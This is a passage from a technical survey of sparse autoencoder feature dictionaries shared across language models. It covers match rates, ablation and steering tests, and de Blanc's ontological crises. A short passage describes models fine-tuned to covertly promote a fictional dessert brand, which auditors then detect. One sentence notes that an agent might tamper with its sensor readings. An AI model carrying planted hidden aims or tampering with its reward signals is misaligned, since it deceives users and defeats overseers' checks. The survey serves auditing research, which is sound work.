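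With raw totals, model B's activations alone determine the selection because they are about 100 times as large as model A's, and the two selected features are medical advice and hospitals. With scaled votes, model A's strongest feature, uncertainty, takes second place instead. The scaling affects only the vote, and each model keeps its original activations for the selected features, which preserves information about their strength.

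In the other half of the steps, one randomly chosen model determines the 128 features used for all the models. This prepares each model for use on its own, when the others don't contribute to the selection.

Finally, each decoder has to reconstruct its model from that model's own activations and also from the activations of every other model. For a reconstruction of model *n* from model *m*,

$$\hat{x}_{m \to n} = W^n_{\text{dec}}\big(s\,a_m \odot \mathbf{1}_I\big) + b_n$$

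where $\mathbf{1}_I$ sets every unselected feature to zero and *s* corrects for the difference in scale between the two encoders' outputs. If feature 512 meant medical advice in Llama and cooking in Gemma, Llama's activations would produce the wrong vector for Gemma, and the loss would rise.

Ognev and colleagues removed these components one at a time in a smaller experiment.

| Component removed | What changed |
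|---|---|
| Scaling of votes | Gemma's share of the vote was 93% instead of 25% |
| Selection by a single model | Gemma's explained variance when selecting alone fell from 0.727 to 0.155 |
| Reconstruction of other models | Explained variance across models fell from 0.602 to 0.042 |

The first of these failures is easy to miss, because the training loss stays the same when one model takes over the vote.

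### What sharing costs in reconstruction

When each model selects its own features, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs with the same number of features. The table also shows how well the models predict text when the reconstructions replace their activations. A score of 1 means predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 means they are no better than with the average vector.

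| Dictionary | Explained variance | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |

Some changes in the models' predictions do not show up in the average loss. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was about 20% higher for SharedSAE (0.330) than for the separate SAEs (0.274).

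SPARC's low average comes largely from Gemma, where it explained only 0.251 of the variance. Ognev and colleagues had to adapt both earlier methods to language models, and they wrote their own version of the Universal SAE because they found no published code.

### Why each model should choose alone

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature means the same thing in each model. One test, also used for separately trained dictionaries, is to correlate the feature's activations in two models over the same text. But if the active features are selected jointly for both models, the correlation can be high even when the feature's activation strengths in the two models are unrelated.

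Suppose that joint selection makes a feature active on the same small share of tokens in both models. Where it is active, its strength varies independently in each model, with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The many tokens on which both activations are zero pull the correlation up to about

$$r \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

If *s* is half of μ, the correlation is 0.8, even though one model's strength does not help predict the other's. Under solo selection, by contrast, a model that fails to select the feature gets a zero where the other model has a positive number, which lowers the correlation. The health service would also use the dictionary with solo selection, running only model B.

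The table shows the median correlation per feature under both conditions.

| Dictionary | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, best match | | 0.428 |

SPARC appears to work best when active features are selected jointly across the models, and it fails when they are selected separately for each model. SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is 1.8 times that of separate SAEs, and 86% of its features have a correlation above 0.5, compared with 35% for separate SAEs. At a correlation of 0.785, a linear fit from one model's feature activations to the other's leaves 38% of the variance unexplained.

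These comparisons favour SharedSAE in two ways. First, Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE until it stopped improving, after about 60 passes through the data, but computed the correlations with a version of SPARC trained for only 8 passes and a Universal SAE trained for only 32, although the reconstruction scores above come from longer-trained versions. Second, each separate SAE covers one layer, so a feature whose counterpart is in another layer has only a poor match. Wang and colleagues searched every layer and got better matches between TopK SAEs (0.643 on average), though their two models share a tokenizer and training data.

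SPARC's median of zero also overstates its failure. When the four models select features independently, their selections still share about 49 of the 128 features for a typical token. Gemma only ever uses 7,719 of SPARC's features, while OLMo uses 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma are therefore compared on a small set of frequently active features, where the median correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs are compared mostly on rarely active features, which correlate poorly across models and pull the overall median down to zero.

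With SharedSAE, each of the four models independently selects 128 features for a token, and about 59 of these are common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Keeping only the common features explains 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128 and 0.746 for the same number of each model's strongest features. The number of common features stayed between 52 and 60 whether the researchers grouped tokens by frequency, type of content or position in the text.

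Agreement is weaker for some rare features. About 3% of SharedSAE's features have a correlation near zero, and the models typically select these about 76 times in 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 times for features with a correlation above 0.5. But rare features can still match well. In the smaller experiment, feature 8319 responded to the word "free" about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest activations fell on the same positions in all four models. The health service would need to check how well its consent feature matches across models.

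### How much of the agreement comes from training

Solo selection removes the agreement that a common selection creates, but training also makes the encoders' activations more alike. Half the time during training, the features selected for one model are used for all four, and the loss rewards activations that other models' decoders can use. In the smaller experiment, removing the reconstruction of other models lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, while each model's own reconstruction hardly changed.

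An encoder can also detect information that its model doesn't use. Suppose model A's activations contain enough information to tell that a text mentions a hospital, but nothing in model A's later layers depends on it. The encoder can still learn a hospital feature because it helps reconstruct the other models' activations. The feature would then correlate well across models even though model A doesn't use it. High correlations under solo selection therefore show that each model's activations contain the information, but not that the models share a concept.

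Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their three signs of sharing, the choice of features and their strength. In one of several checks, they shuffle features among others that are active about equally often, and the correlations fall to about zero. But they shuffle the features after training, so this check can't measure how much agreement the training itself creates.

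Another check used Wikipedia text instead of the educational web pages in the training data. The median correlation fell modestly, from 0.785 to 0.72. Ognev and colleagues consider the result unchanged and conclude that sharing is a property of the models, not of the text. However, the drop suggests that some of the agreement depends on the text.

A third check compares decoder directions, which the voting procedure doesn't affect. For features that all four models use, the SVCCA score between models was 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.31, against 0.00. These results come from a dictionary with less training. They confirm that the models share some geometry, but the evidence is much weaker than the correlations alone would suggest.

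The researchers also built artificial models from 512 known concepts. Training a shared dictionary recovered these concepts as well as training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. However, all the artificial models contained the same concepts, which is the easiest case for a shared dictionary. Planting concepts that only partly overlap would be a more informative test, because it would show whether the dictionary merges them, as a crosscoder can.

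### Whether labels carry over

If the features mean the same thing in each model, one set of labels should be enough. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 features. They had a language model label each feature from the text that activates it, then scored the label separately in each of the four models. They counted a label as clear if it scored at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of clarity.

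Only 10.6% of the combinations of feature and model had a clear single common label. The rate for separate SAEs was no higher, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing a dictionary didn't cause the low coverage.

For 17.2% of the features, the common label was clear in at least one model. These labels had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, including those where they had passed. The two percentages imply that a label passing in one model passes in about two and a half of the four. This is a useful degree of transfer, but the estimate is based on fewer than 20 features.

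Choosing features in advance gave better results. The researchers looked for features that all four models used, that correlated well and that responded to more than a single token, then added a few single-token ones. For 90 of these, they wrote a separate label from each model's strongest examples without looking at the others. In 88 cases, all four labels described the same concept. The selection required the features to activate on similar text, so the labels were often based on similar passages.

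The researchers also searched for particular concepts by comparing pairs of texts that differed in just one respect. Most candidate features failed when checked on other text. Six passed, including features for positive judgments, hypothetical statements and tentative claims.

The last of these, number 27599, is close to the health service's feature for expressed uncertainty. Many of its strongest examples contain words such as "perhaps" or "may", but the strongest one listed for Gemma is a sentence with no visible hedge, about the share of cases in eight US states. An engineer would have to test the feature on medical answers before relying on it.

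### Whether the features have the same effects

Ognev and colleagues report that features' effects on output agree partly across models. They gave each labelled feature one score for how well it detects its concept in the input and another for how strongly it influences the output, then compared the scores across models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. A feature that strongly influences one model's output tends to do so in another, but not reliably. The scores don't measure whether it pushes both models' outputs towards the same words.

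In a direct test, the researchers added the direction of each of 280 features to the models' activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement may be higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, one feature for geological layers raised the scores of English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

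They then increased the strength of 12 features while the models wrote short texts, and had language models judge the texts without being told which had been altered. When a feature was set to roughly the strength it reaches on its strongest natural examples, its concept appeared in 16 to 22 percentage points more of the texts, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised the increase to 30 to 42 points but made the texts noticeably less coherent. Random features at the same strength had almost no effect.

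Features for broad topics worked best. Strengthening the geology feature changed the topic in all four models, but features for month names or citation years did not have the intended effect at any strength. A feature can detect month names without making the model write them. Similarly, the health service might find that its consent feature detects requests for consent in every model but can't make any model write such a request.

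### Attaching a new model

The main practical advantage of a shared dictionary is that new models can be added later. Ognev and colleagues freeze the encoders and decoders of the original models and train only an encoder, decoder and biases for the new one. The original models jointly determine which features the new model uses on half of the training steps, and the new model alone determines them on the rest. Existing features keep their numbers and labels, and after training the new model can be used without the others.

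To test this, they trained a dictionary on three of their four models and attached the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. They then attached three more models to the full dictionary: Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four blocks; a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions; and Hunyuan-1.8B, from the Chinese company Tencent.

| Model attached | Explained variance compared with its own SAE |
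|---|---|
| Each of the original four in turn (average) | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101.0% |

The comparison SAEs in the first row explain slightly less variance than the fully trained SAEs in the earlier table. Measured against the fully trained SAEs, the average is about 95%. Attaching each of the four took less than 50 minutes on one GPU, while training the full dictionary took about four hours.

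The step in which features are selected using the new model alone was essential. When features were selected using only Qwen3.5, the dictionary explained 0.779 of the variance with this step and only 0.349 without it.

The attached models also used the features much as the original ones did. Their median correlation with the original models was about 0.785, the same as among the original four. For the tentative-claims feature, correlations with the original models ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the three attached models.

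Ognev and colleagues conclude that labels made on base models carry over to the instruction-trained Llama without loss. Reconstruction alone can't establish this, and the dictionary already covered the base version of the same Llama, which makes transfer easier than in most cases. The training text was also web pages without the special tokens that mark turns, so the result provides little evidence about how the features behave during a chat.

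If the health service had written its rule in a shared dictionary, it could attach model B and keep the feature numbers. It would still have to reset the thresholds, because SharedSAE preserves each model's natural scale.

### Mapping a new model onto an existing atlas

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) reuse labelled features without training several models together. They start from an SAE whose features are already labelled, which they call a concept atlas. They use one for Gemma 2 2B. For each passage in a large sample, they record the highest activation of every atlas feature and of every unit in the new model, then fit a linear map between the two sets of numbers. This works across tokenizers but loses where in the passage each concept occurred.

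The simplest version of the map is *orthogonal Procrustes*, which allows only rotations and reflections. An engineer picks one or more atlas features, and the map returns a score for each unit of the new model. Units with high scores are related to the chosen concept. For example, the atlas feature for chess led to a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that was active on notes about chess moves. The whole list of scores also serves as a direction for steering.

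The method requires no new SAE, but it gives the new model no sparse features of its own. The health service would get a direction for medical advice in model B, but not three separate features whose activations it could use in the rule.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a joint dictionary on a panel of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. To add a fifth model, they fit only a decoder. They always compute feature activations from the panel, so they have to run all four panel models on every text they give the new model. An active feature for medical advice therefore shows that the panel detected medical advice, not that the new model did. The new model's decoder shows only how the feature relates to that model's activations.

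The atlas also fit the models loosely. It left between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained for models in the panel, and 59% for Mistral 7B and 73% for Qwen2.5-7B when these two were outside it.

Wu and Che train a second SAE on this remainder, which the atlas fails to reconstruct. They trained Mistral and Qwen to promote three odd things, including a fictional brand of dessert, and looked for features that separated this behaviour from ordinary answers. A feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the corresponding feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder.

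Features found this way are guaranteed only to lie outside what the atlas can reconstruct, although the paper describes them as outside the panel by construction. The atlas leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so the remainder may include many concepts that the panel models also have. Still, a second dictionary of this kind could address a weakness of SharedSAE, whose frozen set of features has none for a concept that only the new model has learned. If that concept is rare, its absence will barely lower the explained variance, so the gap would be easy to miss.

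Ognev and colleagues compared their method with simplified versions of these two by attaching Gemma to a dictionary trained on the other three models.

| Way of attaching Gemma | Median correlation | Features all four select (of 128) | Explained variance compared with its own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 0.785 | 60.3 | 98.4% |
| Linear map into Qwen3's activations | 0.722 | 57.5 | 69.2% |
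| New decoder only | | | 79.5% |

SharedSAE scores best on every measure, but the second row is perhaps the most informative. The linear map there was trained only to predict Qwen3's activation vectors from Gemma's, not to make individual features agree, yet Gemma's features correlated at 0.722 with those of the other models. So most of a newly attached model's agreement with the others doesn't depend on training its encoder to choose the same features. However, the map could be recovering information that Gemma doesn't use.

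### Aligning the activations first

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) map the models' activation vectors into a common 3,072-dimensional space before training an SAE. Each model has one linear adapter into this space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks. The training loss penalizes reconstruction errors within and between models. It also pulls vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.

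The space was trained on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, then frozen. OLMo 2 7B was then attached by training only its two adapters, for which 10,000 text positions were nearly enough. The SAE was trained on vectors from the first four models, with no indication of which model each came from. It has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

For the same text, any two models share about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number active in both divided by the number active in either). Pairs that include OLMo overlap just as much, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

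Kim and colleagues also compared the texts that activate individual features most strongly. For 590 candidate features, less than 2% of the dictionary, the median overlap was 0.569. They picked their two printed examples, features for numbers and for nationalities, from the best-matching group, so these have higher overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82.

The common SAE raised the models' prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for separate SAEs trained on each model's own activations. Kim and colleagues report that the common SAE retains 94% to 99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness. Those percentages look high because they are measured against a baseline that sets the activations to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7.

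Not every model can join a shared dictionary. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a simple linear map could connect each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B well enough to recognise the same text among 4,096 alternatives. Of the nine candidates in their table, four succeeded at least 98% of the time. The researchers left out the other five, which included Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B and succeeded less than 5% of the time. A smaller Gemma 3 model did join SharedSAE, so failing this test doesn't mean that a model lacks the relevant features. But the overlap figures describe models chosen because they were easy to align.

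### What remains untested

SharedSAE's results come from models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters and from English text. Kim and colleagues attached models with up to 14.8 billion parameters to their common space, but report the overlap of SAE features only for the five main models.

The choice of layer also affects the results. When Ognev and colleagues used layers near the middle of the models instead of at 85% of their depth in the smaller experiment, explained variance across models rose from 0.602 to 0.652. The main results may therefore not come from the most favourable depth. A rule that combines features from several layers would need a shared dictionary for each layer.

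Sharing the numbering doesn't guarantee one feature per concept, either. Two features in the smaller experiment respond to the word "United". Such a split causes less trouble here than between separate dictionaries, because every model has the same two features. Once the engineers had found both, they could use the pair in every model, but if they missed one, the rule would miss the same cases in every model.

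The largest open question is whether retraining the shared dictionary would produce the same features. Ognev and colleagues trained it from three seeds, and explained variance differed by no more than 0.003. That comparison covers only reconstruction, and SAEs can reconstruct almost equally well while sharing few features. The dictionaries trained on three models at a time had equally strong internal agreement, but this doesn't show that they all contained the same features. The health service doesn't need an answer as long as it keeps one frozen dictionary and attaches new models to it. If it has to retrain the dictionary, for example to include a concept that the original models lacked, it would need to match the old features to the new ones again.

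## Whether matched features have the same effect on the model

Most matching methods so far compare the inputs that activate features and the features' directions. But increasing the activation of a matched consent feature will make model B ask for consent only if the feature also has the right effect on the output.

### Why a good match can have the wrong effect

Two matched features can have different effects because they point in different directions, because they activate on different tokens or at different strengths, or because later layers respond differently to what they add.

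The decoder cosine measures only how two features differ in direction, so it can miss differences in their effects on the model. Li (2026) showed this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by copying trained SAEs, keeping every decoder direction in place but shuffling the encoder weights among the features. Each feature and its counterpart in the copy then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but were active on different inputs. For 640 such pairs, Li removed the feature and, separately, its counterpart, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. The two changes were not close for any pair.

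Activation correlations have a different weakness. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that a feature's activity on a concept is evidence that the two occur together, not that the model uses the feature. In a small test on a production SAE, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that 14% of features were causally inert. A handful of features in that SAE were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

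A shared name doesn't show that two matched features have the same effect on the model either. Li's experiments used photographs with outlined and labelled objects, so Li could name a feature after an object category that accounted for at least half of its activation. Fewer than one feature in ten got a name this way. In 30 matched pairs, both features had names but removing them had different effects. The two features had the same name in 29 of those pairs.

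### Ablating, substituting and steering

Researchers can compare the effects of two matched features in three ways:

- **Ablate both.** Remove each feature in a separate run and compare the two changes in the output.
- **Substitute one for the other.** Remove a feature's contribution, add its match's contribution instead, and check that the output stays the same. Cao and colleagues tested matches between layers in this way.
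- **Steer with both.** Add each feature's direction to the activations and compare what the model writes, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with Llama and Qwen.

Ablation tests a feature at the strengths it naturally reaches, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. But it can't test a feature that is inactive throughout the test text. If model B never asks for consent, there may be no consent feature to remove, and the health service would have to use steering instead. Steering uses only the decoder direction, so it can't detect that two features are normally active on different tokens, and its result depends on the chosen strength.

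### How often an ablation carries over to another seed

Li's main experiment applied the ablation test to thousands of feature pairs from SAEs trained with different seeds on the same vision encoder, a model that turns an image into one vector per patch. The results provide a baseline for how similar the effects of matched features are when only the SAE's seed changes, but they give no direct evidence about features matched across two different language models.

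The encoders were DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and used the Hungarian algorithm to match them to features in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

Let *h* be the encoder's activations at the layer where the SAE is trained, $a_i$ the contribution of feature *i*, and *g* the remaining layers. The effect of ablating the feature is

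$$\delta_i = g(h - a_i) - g(h)$$

If $\delta'$ is the effect of ablating its match, the *output error* of the pair is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over 500 images that Li had kept out of the SAEs' training. A pair passes if its output error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. A matched effect in the same direction but half as large just passes. So does one of equal size whose direction is about 29 degrees off. If the match has no effect at all, the error is 1.

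The measure depends on which feature comes first. If one feature's effect is exactly half the other's, the pair passes when the feature with the larger effect comes first but fails, with an error of 1, when the order is reversed. So if the health service is replacing a feature of model A, it should put that feature first.

In the results below, a strong match is a pair of features whose decoder and encoder cosine similarities are both above 0.7, much like the rule Paulo and Belrose used.

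| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches, of 2,560 pairs | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

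No pair without a strong match passed, so high cosines seem to be necessary here. But 11% to 41% of the strong matches also failed, so counting strong matches overstates how many features have the same effect.

These passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Li matched the sampled features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In another control, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same overall statistics as the encoder's activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

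Li chose a bound of 0.25, but the order of the settings is the same with other bounds. For DINOv2 at layer 6, the pass rate is 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. For the smaller DINOv2 SAE, the corresponding rates are 61.1% and 74.9%.

The reason the settings differ so much is less clear. Li developed the test on DINOv2 at layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the rate to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. But the SAEs at layer 6 also had by far the largest number of active features, and Lim and colleagues found that dictionaries agree much less when many features can be active at once. The low rate may therefore come more from the SAEs than from the layer.

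The features that passed in all four other SAEs usually contributed more to reconstruction. In nine of the ten larger SAEs, they reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The advantage was less consistent in the smaller SAEs, where most features passed. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that masking stable features damages GPT-2 more than masking unstable ones.

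### Predicting the effect from one layer

For DINOv2 at layer 6, the ablation test takes about a second per pair because it runs all the later layers. Li also tried a faster measure, the *layer error*, which compares what the two features add at the layer where they are removed.

Suppose that the features have directions *d* and *d′* of length 1 and activations $z_t$ and $z'_t$ on token *t*. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

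$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert z'_t d' - z_t d \rVert^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t'^2 + \sum_t z_t^2 - 2c\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, $r = \sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2 / \sum_t z_t^2}$ is the ratio of the two features' overall strengths, and ρ is the cosine between their lists of activations. ρ is close to the ordinary correlation when both features are rarely active.

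Take two features of equal overall strength (*r* = 1) with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an activation cosine of 0.8. These numbers look good, but the layer error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

which is more than twice the bound of 0.25. With a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an activation cosine of 0.95, the error falls to 0.18 and the pair passes. At equal strength, the product of the two cosines has to be at least 0.875.

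Rescaling one of the features doesn't help much. The best choice is *r* = *cρ*, which gives an error of 1 − (*cρ*)², so the first pair's error falls only to 0.48.

The formula also shows that the usual matching threshold is lenient. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 and identical activations have a layer error of 0.6, and rescaling can reduce it only to 0.51. No pair with a decoder cosine below about 0.87 can pass. If two features have equal strength and an activation cosine of 0.90, close to the median correlation that Lim and colleagues found for stable features, they need a decoder cosine of at least 0.97 to pass. Some features that count as stable in language models might therefore fail a test of this kind.

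Li predicted that a pair would pass the output test if its layer error was at most 0.25. This rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86, even with thresholds fitted in advance (0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder). Li devised the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

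The layer rule predicts nearly every outcome without using anything that happens after the edited layer. So when an ablation failed to carry over, the cause was usually a difference between the two features' contributions, not the way the later layers processed them. At least one pair was an exception. On a third set of images, its layer error was 0.178 but its output error was 0.451, which means the later layers enlarged the difference.

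Li recommends using the layer error to screen pairs and the full test for edits whose final effect matters. For DINOv2 at layer 6, the layer-error comparison took about 0.01 seconds per pair, not counting the pass up to that layer, which both tests need.

### Replacing one feature with several

A pair might also fail because the second SAE splits the first feature into several. Li tested this by building two kinds of replacement. *Greedy selection* adds features of the second SAE one at a time, up to eight, as long as each brings the total contribution closer to the original. *Ridge regression* fits a weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the second SAE.

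| Replacement | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Neither helped much. Among the pairs without a strong match, no more than 11 passed in any setting, even with the weighted sum, so clean splits explain few of the failures. Li compared only dictionaries of equal size, but clean splits might explain more failures between dictionaries of different sizes, since Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries split the features of smaller ones.

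The second SAE may still have the information. In the earlier example, one SAE describes a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The first SAE writes a vector at 60 degrees as the sum of its 0-degree and 120-degree directions, so removing the 0-degree feature leaves the 120-degree part. The second SAE writes the same vector with its 60-degree feature alone. Removing any amount of that feature only shortens the vector, so no choice of weights has the same effect on this vector. Likewise, a combination of model B's features might detect medical advice well enough but not remove exactly what model A's feature removed.

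### Different SAEs for the same language model

Li compared SAEs trained with the same recipe, but in language models the recipe can change what a feature does. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is obvious which of these features should match. They used public SAEs for six language models and measured how ablating a feature changed the model's score for that feature's word.

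Ablation lowered the score on average in most of the tested layers, with a statistically significant effect in 178 of 208 cases. But the individual effects were often small. Ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, 38% of features for function words such as "the", and only 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

The result also depended on which collection the SAE came from. Cho and colleagues report that, on the same base model, features from Gemma Scope and from a set of BatchTopK SAEs had a lasting effect on the word's score, while features from LlamaScope were locally redundant. After an ablation with LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Changing only the activation rule reversed the difference between the SAEs, so they suspect that other parts of the training recipe are responsible.

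They argue that if effects differ even in this simplest case, the effects of complex features are probably at least as unstable, though they have not shown this directly. The health service could therefore find two consent features that detect the same requests, even though only one affects its model's behavior when removed.

Features can also reappear across seeds without having a detectable effect on the task being studied. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The crosscoder features specific to one version were reproducible across seeds. But in 100 paired trials, ablating them did not have a more specific effect on the task than a random change of the same magnitude. Other studies also need such a control, because any sufficiently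 large change to the activations will disturb a model's output.

### What changes between two language models

Li could subtract one effect from the other because both were vectors at the output of the same encoder. With two language models, researchers have to compare something both models produce, such as next-token probabilities. If the tokenizers differ, researchers can compare the probabilities directly only for pieces of text that are tokens in both models.

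For each token in both vocabularies, the engineers could record how much an ablation changes the logarithm of its probability, and then calculate the output error from these changes. Suppose that a chatbot's answer has reached "This" and the next word could be "may". In model A, removing the uncertainty feature lowers the probability of "may" from 0.30 to 0.10, a change of −1.10 in the logarithm. In model B, removing the matched feature lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.18. For this token alone, the output error is

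$$\left(\frac{-0.18 + 1.10}{1.10}\right)^2 \approx 0.70$$

The pair fails the test, although ablating either feature makes its model less likely to hedge. Model B might have other features that also promote "may", or its later layers might give this one less weight. Agreement at the layer where the features are active therefore predicts their effects less reliably here than in Li's experiments, where the later layers were identical.

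Whether such a failure matters depends on the purpose. If the engineers want to make the model express more uncertainty, a weaker effect on the right words may be acceptable because they can increase the feature's strength. But if the feature promotes the wrong words, a higher strength will promote them more. As with match rates, the engineers would also need a seed baseline, which here is the share of ablation effects that carry over between two dictionaries of model A.

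None of the cross-model studies in the earlier sections ablated a large sample of matched features in both models and compared the changes in output. The closest evidence is from SharedSAE, whose features had only partly similar effects in different models.

### Whole directions and behaviours

The evidence is somewhat better for directions that control a whole behaviour. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports that GPT-2 models of different sizes each control subject-verb agreement through a single axis. Flipping a model's activations along that axis makes it write plural verbs for singular subjects and singular verbs for plural ones. Linear maps can also transfer some behaviours from one model to another. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors for languages this way, though many of the vectors lost much of their effect.

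These results don't show that individual features match. A steering direction can combine many features, and it may still work even if some of them have poor counterparts in the other model. The health service could therefore transfer a direction that makes model B ask for consent, yet find no single feature that does so.

Similarity between whole representations is an even weaker guide to how models use them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which is high when problems with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. Rotating a model's representations does not change it.

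Pairs of models were slightly more similar on problems where they gave different answers (a CKA of 0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). They were also more similar on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved, except in mathematics, where the reverse held. Models with random weights had a higher average similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high CKA need not reflect anything the models have learned.

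Usama and Chang then tested whether information shared by different models affects their answers. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of the answers.

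Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode this information without using it, but the evidence is thin. The 1.5% comes from only five problems that all 14 models in the main comparison had solved. That makes at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

The probe may also have detected how hard a problem was, which would help predict whether a model answers correctly but wouldn't determine its answer. Removing that information should change few answers, even if the model uses it for something else, such as expressing uncertainty. A low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't show that features shared by several models generally have no effect.

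Usama and Chang found that CKA averaged 0.875 in layers before the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in layers after it. They infer that findings about how models process their input should carry over between models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. But they also give a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. SharedSAE's features come from about 85% of the way through each model. If Usama and Chang are right, features that late should transfer poorly, yet many of them correlate well across models. The health service therefore can't tell from the layer alone whether its consent feature will work in model B.

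## Whether a specification written in features can be carried to another model

Moving the health service's rule to model B is an example of what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. In that paper, the agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's *ontology*, its model of what the world contains.

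De Blanc's example is an agent that understands classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so the agent can't tell how good a state is after it upgrades to quantum physics. Its designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might tamper with whatever produces the readings.

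### Translating a utility function

Suppose the agent has a utility function *U* on its old ontology $O_0$ and now adopts a new one, $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent can then evaluate a new state *s* by translating it back and applying the old function:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\varphi(s))$$

If the translation is uncertain, φ(*s*) is a probability distribution over old states, and the agent uses the average utility.

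A good map should let each ontology reproduce the other's predictions. For each action *x*, let the matrices $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ give the probabilities of moving between states, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the probability of each sensor reading in each state. If ψ is a second map, from old states to new ones, de Blanc wants

$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \varphi \approx T_1^x \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0\, \varphi \approx A_1$$

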